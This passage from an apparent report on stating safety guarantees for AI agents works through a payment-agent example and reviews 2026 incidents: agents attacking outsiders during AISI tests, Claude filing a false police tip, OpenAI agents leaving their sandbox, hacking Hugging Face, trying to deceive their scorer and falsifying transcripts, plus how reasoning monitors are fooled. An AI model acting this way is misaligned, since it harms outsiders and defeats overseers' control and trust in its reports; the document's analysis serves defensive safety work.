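The payment company could easily create one. Suppose it gives a manager 60 new suppliers to approve each day, shows only the agent's summaries and complains about delays. When a fake supplier gets through, the company's records will show that the manager clicked "accept" but may not show that careful review was impossible, so the approval step would have protected the company's reputation more than its money.

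*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseers' sense of responsibility. After a simulated drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The paper notes that moral responsibility usually requires both knowledge and a causal role. Overseers who feel powerless may make less effort, although people's feelings do not settle who deserves blame.

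This complicates the advice to name someone who is responsible for each property. Naming someone helps only if that person has the information, time and authority the responsibility requires. Otherwise, a statement of guarantees can create a moral crumple zone. The company should be responsible for the manager's working conditions, and the manager should be responsible only for decisions made under conditions that allow careful review.

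### Where review works

Human review can still add protection. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. They also watched recordings of an agent doing eight other tasks, and could stop the recordings. According to the paper's table, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. For boxes ticked in advance, avoidance rose from 33% when people worked alone to 80% when they supervised.

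Participants often did this by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, without recognising the trick. They also reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations than when they worked alone, because they concentrated on the agent's chosen path. The study used the agent that had been best at avoiding such designs, so both the agent and the person contributed to the gain. But the result shows that an overseer doesn't always need to understand exactly what is wrong with an action to stop it.

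The timing of checks also matters. Frequent checks interrupt the user, but if the only check comes at the end, an early mistake can force the agent to redo everything. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off and places checks where they minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. These results concern efficiency and don't show that people would catch a well-hidden attack.

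Designers can also reduce the harm from a missed problem. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and other reversible steps, with a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. The payment service could hold the first payment to any new supplier for three days. This would give the manager a second chance to stop a fraud and the company time to confirm the account by phone.

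Some problems are better left to software from the start. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor behind their interface as an automatic gate. For one agent, it reduced the share of unsafe effects that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor detected 89.2% of violations in tests, so it can't guarantee safety either. But it can do tiring work, such as tracing a file back through 12 steps, which could leave reviewers more time for questions that the records cannot answer.

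### Decisions that need a person

Some of those questions are about what people want. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to have an agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ticket prices varied by day, and three people noticed this. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekends. A more capable agent could have pointed out the choice, but it would have had to ask each person which calculation they wanted. Participants also changed their goals once they saw what was available. The researchers therefore expect user review to remain important even as models improve.

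In the study of manipulative websites, people gladly delegated searching and form-filling but wanted to make financial decisions themselves, especially hard-to-reverse ones. The paper argues that people should also keep control over accepting legal terms and disclosing personal data, because these choices involve value judgements and legal obligations.

People don't necessarily make such decisions well, and "accept this supplier" combines two questions. The first is whether the company wants to do business with the supplier. The manager decides this, and a recorded approval is good evidence of the decision if the manager understood the request. The second is whether the supplier exists and owns the bank account, which is a question of fact that the manager can get wrong. The company can check those facts against a public register and with the bank before the request reaches the manager.

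## Incidents that showed what safety had depended on

Experiments can measure how often people catch a planted problem, but a system's designers may be wrong about which problems people will face when the system is in use. Accident investigators can compare what the designers thought safety depended on with what it actually depended on. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are a well-documented example, and three incidents from 2026 involve AI agents.

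### The pilots in Boeing's safety assessment

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. This triggered MCAS, software that moves the stabiliser (the horizontal surface at the tail) to push the nose down.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and its safety assessment relied on the pilots to respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) lists Boeing's assumptions: pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, could counter it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately adjust the trim to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow memorised procedures. On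 this basis, Boeing rated the failure "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less evidence that the failure is rare.

Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The same fault therefore created the emergency and distracted the pilots who had to handle it. This is a common-cause failure, much like the one that misled the Welsh signallers.

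The Safety Board found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. The pilots were trying to counteract the software, so this was not automation bias. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser. Pilots could therefore save the aircraft, but Boeing could not count on them to do so. Boeing's argument depended on pilots being able to counter MCAS, but Boeing had left it out of their manual, so they did not know about the system.

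Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. When the US Federal Aviation Administration let it fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared two sensors and stayed off if they disagreed. It could act only once each time the angle became too high, and only weakly enough that pilots could still counter it by pulling on the column. The design now enforced part of the safety that had depended on pilots' judgement, and pilots had to complete new simulator training for the rest. The Safety Board recommended that safety assessments consider the combined effect on pilots of all the alerts a fault triggers.

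### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading AI models. In July 2026, it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs acted against real people and organisations on the internet, and staff catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI has found no resulting harm.

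The test settings were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. However, some agents went beyond that scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

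AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that isolated them from its other systems. This isolation held, and no agent tried to break out. But the virtual machines could not stop agents with open internet access from harming outsiders. Preventing that harm depended largely on the models' training. AISI had not specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way or deceive people, and explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had accepted the risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

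Two outsiders who had never agreed to be part of AISI's safety arrangements helped to protect themselves. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

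The figures give only a rough idea of how often such behaviour occurs, even in this test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This would be consistent with a true rate between about 10% and 36% if the runs were independent, but they were not fully so, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The 19 actions are even less independent, since most came from one agent's sustained effort.

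AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It then resumed most of its testing. In a later post, AISI (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Under this requirement, protecting outsiders depends on the architecture rather than on the model's behavior.

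### Could the model's training have been enough?

AISI researchers then examined the assumption about training more closely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, this time with a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample. After the researchers added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

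Anthropic found something similar when it studied a separate incident. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions even when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. When a developer asks a model whether it understands a rule, the right answer is therefore little evidence that the model will follow the rule during a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They examined the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped in the other runs:

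| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
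| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but seemingly for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its score might be higher where an attack is easier. The score for Opus 5.5 is also hard to interpret, because newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test and may behave differently when they don't suspect this. GPT-6 Astra's score might instead overstate how often it would attack in a real environment, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

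The investigation also raises doubts about monitors that read a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. A monitor that accepts those reasons will miss the attack, which is another common-cause failure. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour for the same reason. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode avoids this problem because it doesn't receive the agent's explanations.

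### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports four categories of unintended actions by Claude. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, and the cases as significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September.

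On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a made-up tip about it through a police tip form.

Anthropic presumably expected the exercise to do no harm, and it relied partly on a list of prohibitions for protection. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive. They did not bar it from submitting forms. A longer list might have prevented this tip, but it would still have been a request to the model, which Weng and colleagues call a prompt-only constraint.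 A browser tool that refused to submit any form would have made the protection design-enforced, but it would also have blocked many harmless tasks.

Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter kept the tip from detectives. The police had not set up the filter to guard against Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic could not have known how well it worked. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

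Afterwards, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. While access is off, the protection no longer depends on the wording of the instructions. It will depend partly on the monitoring once access is restored. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A safety case that relied on this classifier would need to include its error rate.

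### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

The most serious of the three incidents also happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI intended its agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. Instead, agents got online, coordinated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data there and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

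OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to deceive the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents believed that the program checked how they had found their answers, although METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

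OpenAI had tested the sandbox meant to isolate the agents. But the sandbox gave the agents access to a shared internal service for installing software, and that service had flaws that nobody knew about. The service was therefore part of the trusted computing base for both isolation from the internet and isolation from other agents. Both failed when the service failed, so an assessment that treated them as independent layers would have been wrong.

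OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a failure of human oversight. In late May, one internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting unauthorised internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and a security team rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. Within days, the agents had made contact again. The leaders of the security response had the authority to keep the tests stopped but did not know how significant the messages were, so they met only some of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues describe.

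Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff made the connection the next day.

These tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. For example, OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI used hindsight from this one to improve the monitors in its review. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would behave this way in a product,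 but it shows how much may depend on the surrounding software. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and now requires such monitoring in tests of its more capable models.

One agent hesitated to attack an outside company because it had no authorisation, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. An approval offers no protection if an agent can write it, so in the payment agent, the payment service would have to get the manager's approval through a channel that no agent can use.

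Second, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. Companies often use transcripts as evidence that an agent behaved well. If agents can alter them, the logging software belongs in the trusted computing base, and somebody has to show that the agent cannot write to the log. Faramesh lists its log as a trusted component, but an agent's safety case could easily omit it.

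The broad findings of METR's investigation are probably sound, but its exact counts are less certain. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

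### What incidents can and cannot show

A single incident can show that an assumption does not always hold. If a safety case assumes that pilots always respond promptly, one flight on which they do not disproves that assumption. An incident can also reveal that safety depended on something nobody had listed, such as a stranger's spam filter.

It is much harder to learn how often an assumption fails. A faulty sensor is known to have set off MCAS on three flights, two of which crashed. Two in three is not a reliable estimate of how often crews fail, because investigators look much harder for faults behind crashes than for faults that a crew handled without trouble. Reports about AI agents have a similar bias because developers and testers choose what to look for and what to publish. AISI is still checking whether similar behaviour went unnoticed in its past tests. The figure of ten runs out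 of 122 gives a rate, but only for one difficult challenge with unusual settings.

Nor do these incidents show that a written statement of assumptions would have prevented them. The published accounts suggest quite different situations beforehand:

| Incident | Assumption that proved false | Situation beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots will promptly recognise and counter unwanted MCAS action | Boeing had stated it, but tested it without the other alerts |
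| Cambrian line | The signallers' screen is independent of the upload | Nobody had written it down as a requirement |
| AISI | Models will not use the internet against outsiders | AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models |
| False police tip | The prohibitions cover every harmful action | Anthropic had written a list that did not mention forms |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The sandbox isolates the agents | OpenAI had tested the sandbox but did not know about the flaws |

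Of the five incidents, the Welsh one best supports writing assumptions down. A written entry might also have helped AISI if it had required a review for each new model. Boeing had already stated its assumption but lacked a realistic test of it. OpenAI could have listed the shared service as a trusted component, which might have led someone to examine it more closely, but the list could not have included a flaw that nobody had found.

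Hindsight makes all of these judgements too easy. Before each incident, the assumption that mattered would have been one of dozens, most of them true, and a busy reviewer might have passed over it.

Harmless violations can provide better evidence about rates, because they are more common and a company can look for them systematically. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. The payment company could similarly audit a sample of register entries each month and look for routes around the payment service, without waiting for a fraud. If it recorded every check as well as every failure, it would know how often each assumption had been false.

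## A worked statement of guarantees for a payment agent

The payment company needs a list of its assumptions before it can record how often they turn out to be false. A statement of guarantees can provide this list. It gives each safety property's kind, the assumptions the property depends on, and who is responsible for them.

The example below uses a version of the payment agent with a cap of €10,000 a day. As before, the payment service takes account numbers from the supplier register, and a manager must accept each new supplier. This version also has a fraud classifier, a model that examines each request before the payment service acts on it and holds suspicious ones for an investigator. All figures are illustrative.

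### The statement

Each entry has eight fields, split here over two tables.

| Entry | Property | Kind | Mechanism | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order cap | The payment service orders at most €10,000 of payments per calendar day | Design-enforced | The service adds each amount to a stored total before it contacts the bank, and refuses orders that would exceed the cap | The code is correct, the total survives a restart and the administrator entered the right cap |
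| Account cap | At most €10,000 leaves the account per calendar day | Conditional | The order cap and the bank's access rules | Nothing else can order payments, and the bank adds no later charges |
| Payee rule | Every order from the service pays an account in the register | Design-enforced | The service reads the account number from the register, never from an email | The code is correct |
| Approval step | No new supplier enters the register before a manager accepts it | Design-enforced | The register software waits for an acceptance from the manager's login | The agent cannot use that login or edit the register |
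| Register | Each entry holds the named supplier's true account number | Conditional | Finance staff confirm new and changed numbers by phone | Staff take the phone number from an independent source |
| Matching | The agent requests payment to the supplier that sent the invoice | Conditional | A language model | The model has not changed, and nobody wrote the invoice to mislead it |
| Classifier | About 90% of fraudulent requests to the service go no further | Conditional | The classifier holds them and an investigator refuses them | New frauds resemble the test set, and investigators refuse every fraud they receive |
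| Manager | The manager refuses about 80% of fake new suppliers | Judgement-dependent | The manager checks public records and phones the supplier | The manager has enough time and the authority to refuse |
| Delivery (non-goal) | The system does not check that goods arrived | None | None | Purchasing staff check deliveries |

| Entry | Evidence | Responsible party | Sign of failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
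| Order cap | Code review, and tests with restarts, simultaneous requests and negative amounts | Payment service team | The day's orders add up to more than €10,000 | Stop all orders |
| Account cap | The bank's list of valid credentials, and attempts to pay without the service | Treasurer | The bank statement shows a payment that the service did not order | Ask the bank to freeze the account |
| Payee rule | Code review, and tests with unlisted accounts | Payment service team | An order names an unlisted account | Stop all orders |
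| Approval step | Attempts to add a supplier with the agent's login | Register software team | An entry has no recorded acceptance | Block the entry and review payments to it |
| Register | No errors in 300 random entries, so below 1% | Head of accounts | A supplier reports a missing payment | Hold payments to that supplier |
| Matching | No errors in 3,000 past invoices, so below 0.1% | Agent team | A weekly sample contains a wrong match | Staff match invoices by hand |
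| Classifier | Missed 30 of 300 known frauds | Fraud team | Staff discover a fraud that it passed | Delay first payments to new suppliers |
| Manager | Caught 40 of 50 planted fakes | Finance director, who sets the manager's workload | The manager catches fewer planted fakes | A second person reviews each new supplier |
| Delivery (non-goal) | None | Head of purchasing | Staff report missing goods | Claim the money back |

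The cap needs two entries because the payment service can count its own orders but cannot control everything the bank does. Spending can exceed some payment providers' limits. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, which describes limits on payment cards, states that totals can lag behind spending by up to 30 seconds and that later tips and fees can take a card over its limit. A company relying on such a limit would have to set it somewhat below €10,000.

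Even a simple counter can have a bug. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for running language-model agents, lets one agent hand part of its budget to another. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget. The next version fixed this. A payment service could make the same mistake with credit notes, so the tests of the order cap include negative amounts. Like the ledger that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the service counts each payment before it contacts the bank, so the total includes payments already on their way.

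There is good evidence that a check like the payee rule works. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, took 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest against a payment agent and replayed them on 14 language models. Where the policy allowed only listed recipients, the models on their own paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs. With a fixed check on each payment, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and over 25,000 permitted payments still went through. Many runs came from the same contest sessions, so Uchibeke calculates the upper bound on the rate of such payments from the 790 separate sessions, which gives 0.38%. Uchibeke works for the company behind the check. The result assumes that the list of recipients is correct and does not show that the permitted payments were legitimate.

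### How often fraud gets through

Suppose 200 requests arrive each working day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, which means one fraudulent request every five working days on average. At this volume, the cap allows an average of only €50 per request, so these figures suit a company with many small bills. Assume for now that every fraudulent request comes from a fake new supplier, so the classifier and the manager both get a chance to stop it.

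| What the manager misses | Frauds that get through per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of frauds, independently of the classifier | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 250 days |
| Half of the frauds the classifier misses | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 100 days |
| Every fraud the classifier misses | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 50 days |

In a year of 250 working days, the company should expect one successful fraud if the misses are independent and five if they always coincide. The last row describes a common-cause failure, which could happen if the classifier and the manager rely on the same forged paperwork.

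With 95% confidence, the tests put the classifier's miss rate between about 7% and 14% and the manager's between about 10% and 34%. Within these ranges, whether the misses coincide matters more than the exact rates. If the misses are independent, even the highest rates give only one successful fraud in about 105 days, whereas if they always coincide, even the lowest rates give one in about 71 days.

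The company can learn little from its existing test about how often the manager catches fakes that the classifier misses, because the classifier would have missed only about five of the 50 planted fakes. It would learn more by planting fakes that the classifier has already missed. If the manager caught 25 of 50 such fakes, the middle row of the table would be the best estimate.

Frauds that use a supplier already in the register never reach the manager. For example, a criminal might take over a real supplier's mailbox and send invoices for work nobody ordered, or a fake supplier might have got onto the register earlier. If half of all frauds were of this type, 0.012 a day, or about one every 83 days, would get through even if misses were independent.

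In all these cases, the cap limits the daily loss to €10,000 but does not limit the total loss. A fake supplier could collect money every day, or collect €20,000 within minutes by billing just before and just after midnight. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, describes a related problem in which an authorisation can stay formally valid after the trust behind it has broken down. The company could limit the total loss by making approvals expire and setting a monthly cap for each new supplier.

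Real fraud is also less evenly spread than an average of 0.2 a day suggests. IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, lists $3 billion of losses to business email compromise in 2025. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign in August 2026 that sent more than a million emails in which fake executives told accounts staff to pay nearly $50,000. The cap would block a payment of that size. But emails in a campaign tend to resemble one another, so a classifier that misses one may miss many in the same week.

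Honest mistakes could be more common than successful fraud. The matching test rules out only error rates above 0.1%, so there could still be up to 0.2 wrong matches a day. Wrong matches are usually less serious, though, because a genuine supplier may return the money.

### A second payment credential

Now suppose one assumption is false. While building a prototype, a developer saved a second key to the bank account in a settings file that the agent can read. An email then leads the agent to run a script that uses this key to send €30,000 to a stranger.

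Agents do find such keys. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credential problem during a routine task in April 2026. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups.

The second key affects the statement as follows:

| Entry | Still true? | Does it protect against a payment made with the second key? |
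|---|---|---|
| Order cap | Yes | No, because the service never receives the order |
| Account cap | No | No |
| Payee rule | Yes | No, because the key can pay any account |
| Approval step | Yes | No, because the stranger does not need to be in the register |
| Register | Yes | No, because nothing looks up the account number |
| Matching | Yes | No, because there is no invoice to match |
| Classifier | Yes, for requests to the service | No, because it never sees the payment |
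| Manager | Yes | No, because nobody asks for approval |

Only one of the eight guarantees becomes false, but none of the eight prevents the theft. The non-goal is unaffected. If one in ten fraudulent emails led the agent to use the key, the company would suffer an extra theft every 50 days on average, and each theft could empty the account.

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) describe a payment service for agents in *TrustBound* and call complete mediation its "critical deployment obligation". They also show why the service's own records cannot reveal a bypass. In one simulation, they ran the service twice and added a payment that bypassed it in the second run. The total paid rose from 200 cents to 300, but the data the service read about the payments it had on record was identical in both runs.

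Evidence that the account cap has failed therefore has to come from the bank. If the treasurer compares the bank statement with the service's orders every morning, they will discover the theft within a day, but the money may already be gone.

A better defence is to keep little money in the account. The company could top it up to €10,000 once a day and have the bank refuse overdrafts. Neither key could then be used to take more than €10,000 between top-ups. This limit holds only if the bank enforces the balance and neither key gives access to other accounts, but the company no longer needs to have found every key.

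Losses could continue after the agent is paused, because the bank may still be processing earlier orders. In Nandi and colleagues' design, the service records every payment before authorising it. To close the books, it blocks new payments, then waits until each recorded payment has either gone through or permanently lost its authority. The researchers proved in Lean that this prevents further payments, and that truthful reports from the payment provider then give a complete account of past ones. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the service, so the company would also have to cancel the second key and ask the bank what that key had been used for.

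### From the statement to a safety case

The statement lists properties but does not argue that they are good enough. For that, somebody has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Suppose the board accepts losses of up to €10,000 a day and an average of one successful fraud in 35 working days. A short safety case could then consist of three claims:

| Claim | Support | Assumptions attached |
|---|---|---|
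| Fraud through the payment agent stays within the board's limits | The two claims below | Only the payment service can order payments from the account |
| At most €10,000 leaves the account in a day | Code review and tests of the order cap | The bank adds no later charges, and the administrator entered the right cap |
| Fraud succeeds no more than once in 35 working days on average | The classifier's test on 300 known frauds | At most 0.2 frauds arrive a day, they resemble the test set, and investigators refuse every fraud they receive |

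The assumption about the payment service belongs at the top because both lower claims depend on it. The whole argument fails when the second key is discovered. This failure is easier to see here than in the statement.

The fraud claim uses 35 days instead of 50 because the classifier may miss as many as 14% of frauds. The claim doesn't rely on the manager's review, so it holds even if the manager misses every fraud the classifier misses. The review is still useful, but the company doesn't have to defend the 80% figure. If the board wanted no more than one successful fraud in 100 days, the safety case would need a good measurement of how often the classifier and the manager miss the same fraud.

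*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also includes in its safety case a list of defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, sorted by the part of the argument they attack. One open defeater is that continued use of an agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, which more evidence cannot resolve, according to the paper. The payment company has a similar problem with its investigators. If the classifier wrongly holds 1% of genuine requests, it will hold about two genuine requests a day and 0.18 fraudulent ones. About 11 in 12 held requests would then be genuine, and investigators could get used to releasing them.

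### Compared with a vague claim

The company could instead write that "payments are protected by layered safeguards and human review". This sentence is true whether fraud succeeds once in 250 days or once in 50. It would also stay true after the developer left the second key in the settings file, because the classifier and the manager would still be in place. A reader could not use it to decide what to test or whom to call.

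The guidance in SCSC's standard for safety-case diagrams covers several of these faults. It advises authors to put one claim in each box, and this sentence contains at least two. It describes words such as "effective" and "appropriate" as essentially meaningless unless the author defines them in terms somebody can verify, and "layered" has the same problem. One common error it describes is claiming that a plant has met a requirement for "Defence in Depth" and citing only the plant's design, so readers cannot tell how the design meets the requirement. "Layered" also suggests that the safeguards fail independently, which the company would have to show or list as an assumption.

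The vague sentence could still work as a summary for customers if it linked to the full statement.

### Interactions between entries

One could reasonably object that the statement's rows make the properties look separate, when a combination of them can cause harm even if each row is correct.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved one alternative recipient for each payment but allows at most one substitution. The payer's final plan sends only the payment of 12 to its alternative recipient, so a cap on the total value of substituted payments must be at least 12. A compromised agent can then send 12 to the original recipient and 4 to each of the other three alternatives. Every payment matches an approval and the cap holds, but all 24 units go to the wrong people. Allowing only one substituted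 payment cuts the worst case to 16. No control can do better without rejecting an approved plan, unless the system can verify which plan is current before the payments are due.

Access rights can also connect rows. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company that gives an AI access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. If the payment agent's login could also edit the register and accept suppliers, one malicious email could lead the agent to add a fake supplier and pay it.

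Dependency links partly answer the objection. For each assumption that several entries share, the company lists the entries that would be affected if it were false:

| Shared assumption | Linked entries |
|---|---|
| Only the payment service can order payments | Account cap, and every entry that a payment by another route would avoid |
| The agent cannot use another person's login | Approval step, register, manager |
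| Invoices contain no text that misleads a model | Matching, classifier |
| Forged paperwork does not fool both reviewers | Classifier, manager |

The classifier's entry is "conditional", but it assumes that investigators refuse every fraud they receive, which depends on human judgement. If they released one in ten by mistake, another 0.018 frauds a day would get past them. Without counting any frauds the manager might catch, the total would rise from 0.02 to 0.038 a day, or about one every 26 days, which would exceed the board's limit. The investigators therefore need their own entry, with planted frauds to measure how they perform.

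Eight guarantees form only 28 pairs, so a team could go through them all in an afternoon and ask what would make both guarantees in a pair fail. Few teams would have the patience to do the same for the 56 groups of three. Links also cannot capture an attack that depends on the order of payments, such as Zheng and colleagues' example, and they include only connections that somebody has thought of. The company should therefore also run complete attacks, from the first email to the bank statement, and measure how much money leaves a test account.

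## What developers publish and why explicit statements are uncommon

An outsider writing a statement like the payment company's for a widely used agent would usually have to leave much of it blank. Researchers have found no public safety test results for most of the leading agents, so the evidence column would be empty. Laws and companies' own policies have begun to require more documentation, but a reader would still have to work out which properties the design enforces and which depend on something else.

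### What the AI Agent Index found

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 agents by the end of 2025. They screened 95 candidates found through searches with language models. To be included, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, be able to change things outside the conversation, and work for general tasks without any programming by the user. It also needed substantial public interest or a prominent developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat products with tools (including Claude Code), five browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows.

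Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in total, and a second person reviewed every entry. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence, and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields about safety (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 other fields (8%). Developers therefore publish much less about safety than about other aspects of their agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Developers had published safety evaluations of agentic behaviour for only four of the 13 agents that operated at the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent,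 OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, found a similar imbalance, with ample information about what agents could do and little about how developers managed risk. The second edition changed most of the fields and the inclusion rules, so comparing the two does not show whether disclosure is improving. The 2025 figures are also almost a year old. Anthropic, for example, has since published the miss rates of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

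Missing safety documentation is only a proxy for missing statements of guarantees. Explicit statements may be rarer than the index suggests, because a developer can publish test results without listing any assumptions. But a developer may also give business customers a detailed statement under a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they found nothing public and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Their counts are good evidence of what an outsider can learn, but weaker evidence of what developers have written down. They also left out agents built for one kind of task, such as paying invoices, which could be documented better or worse.

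### OpenAI's measures, sorted by kind

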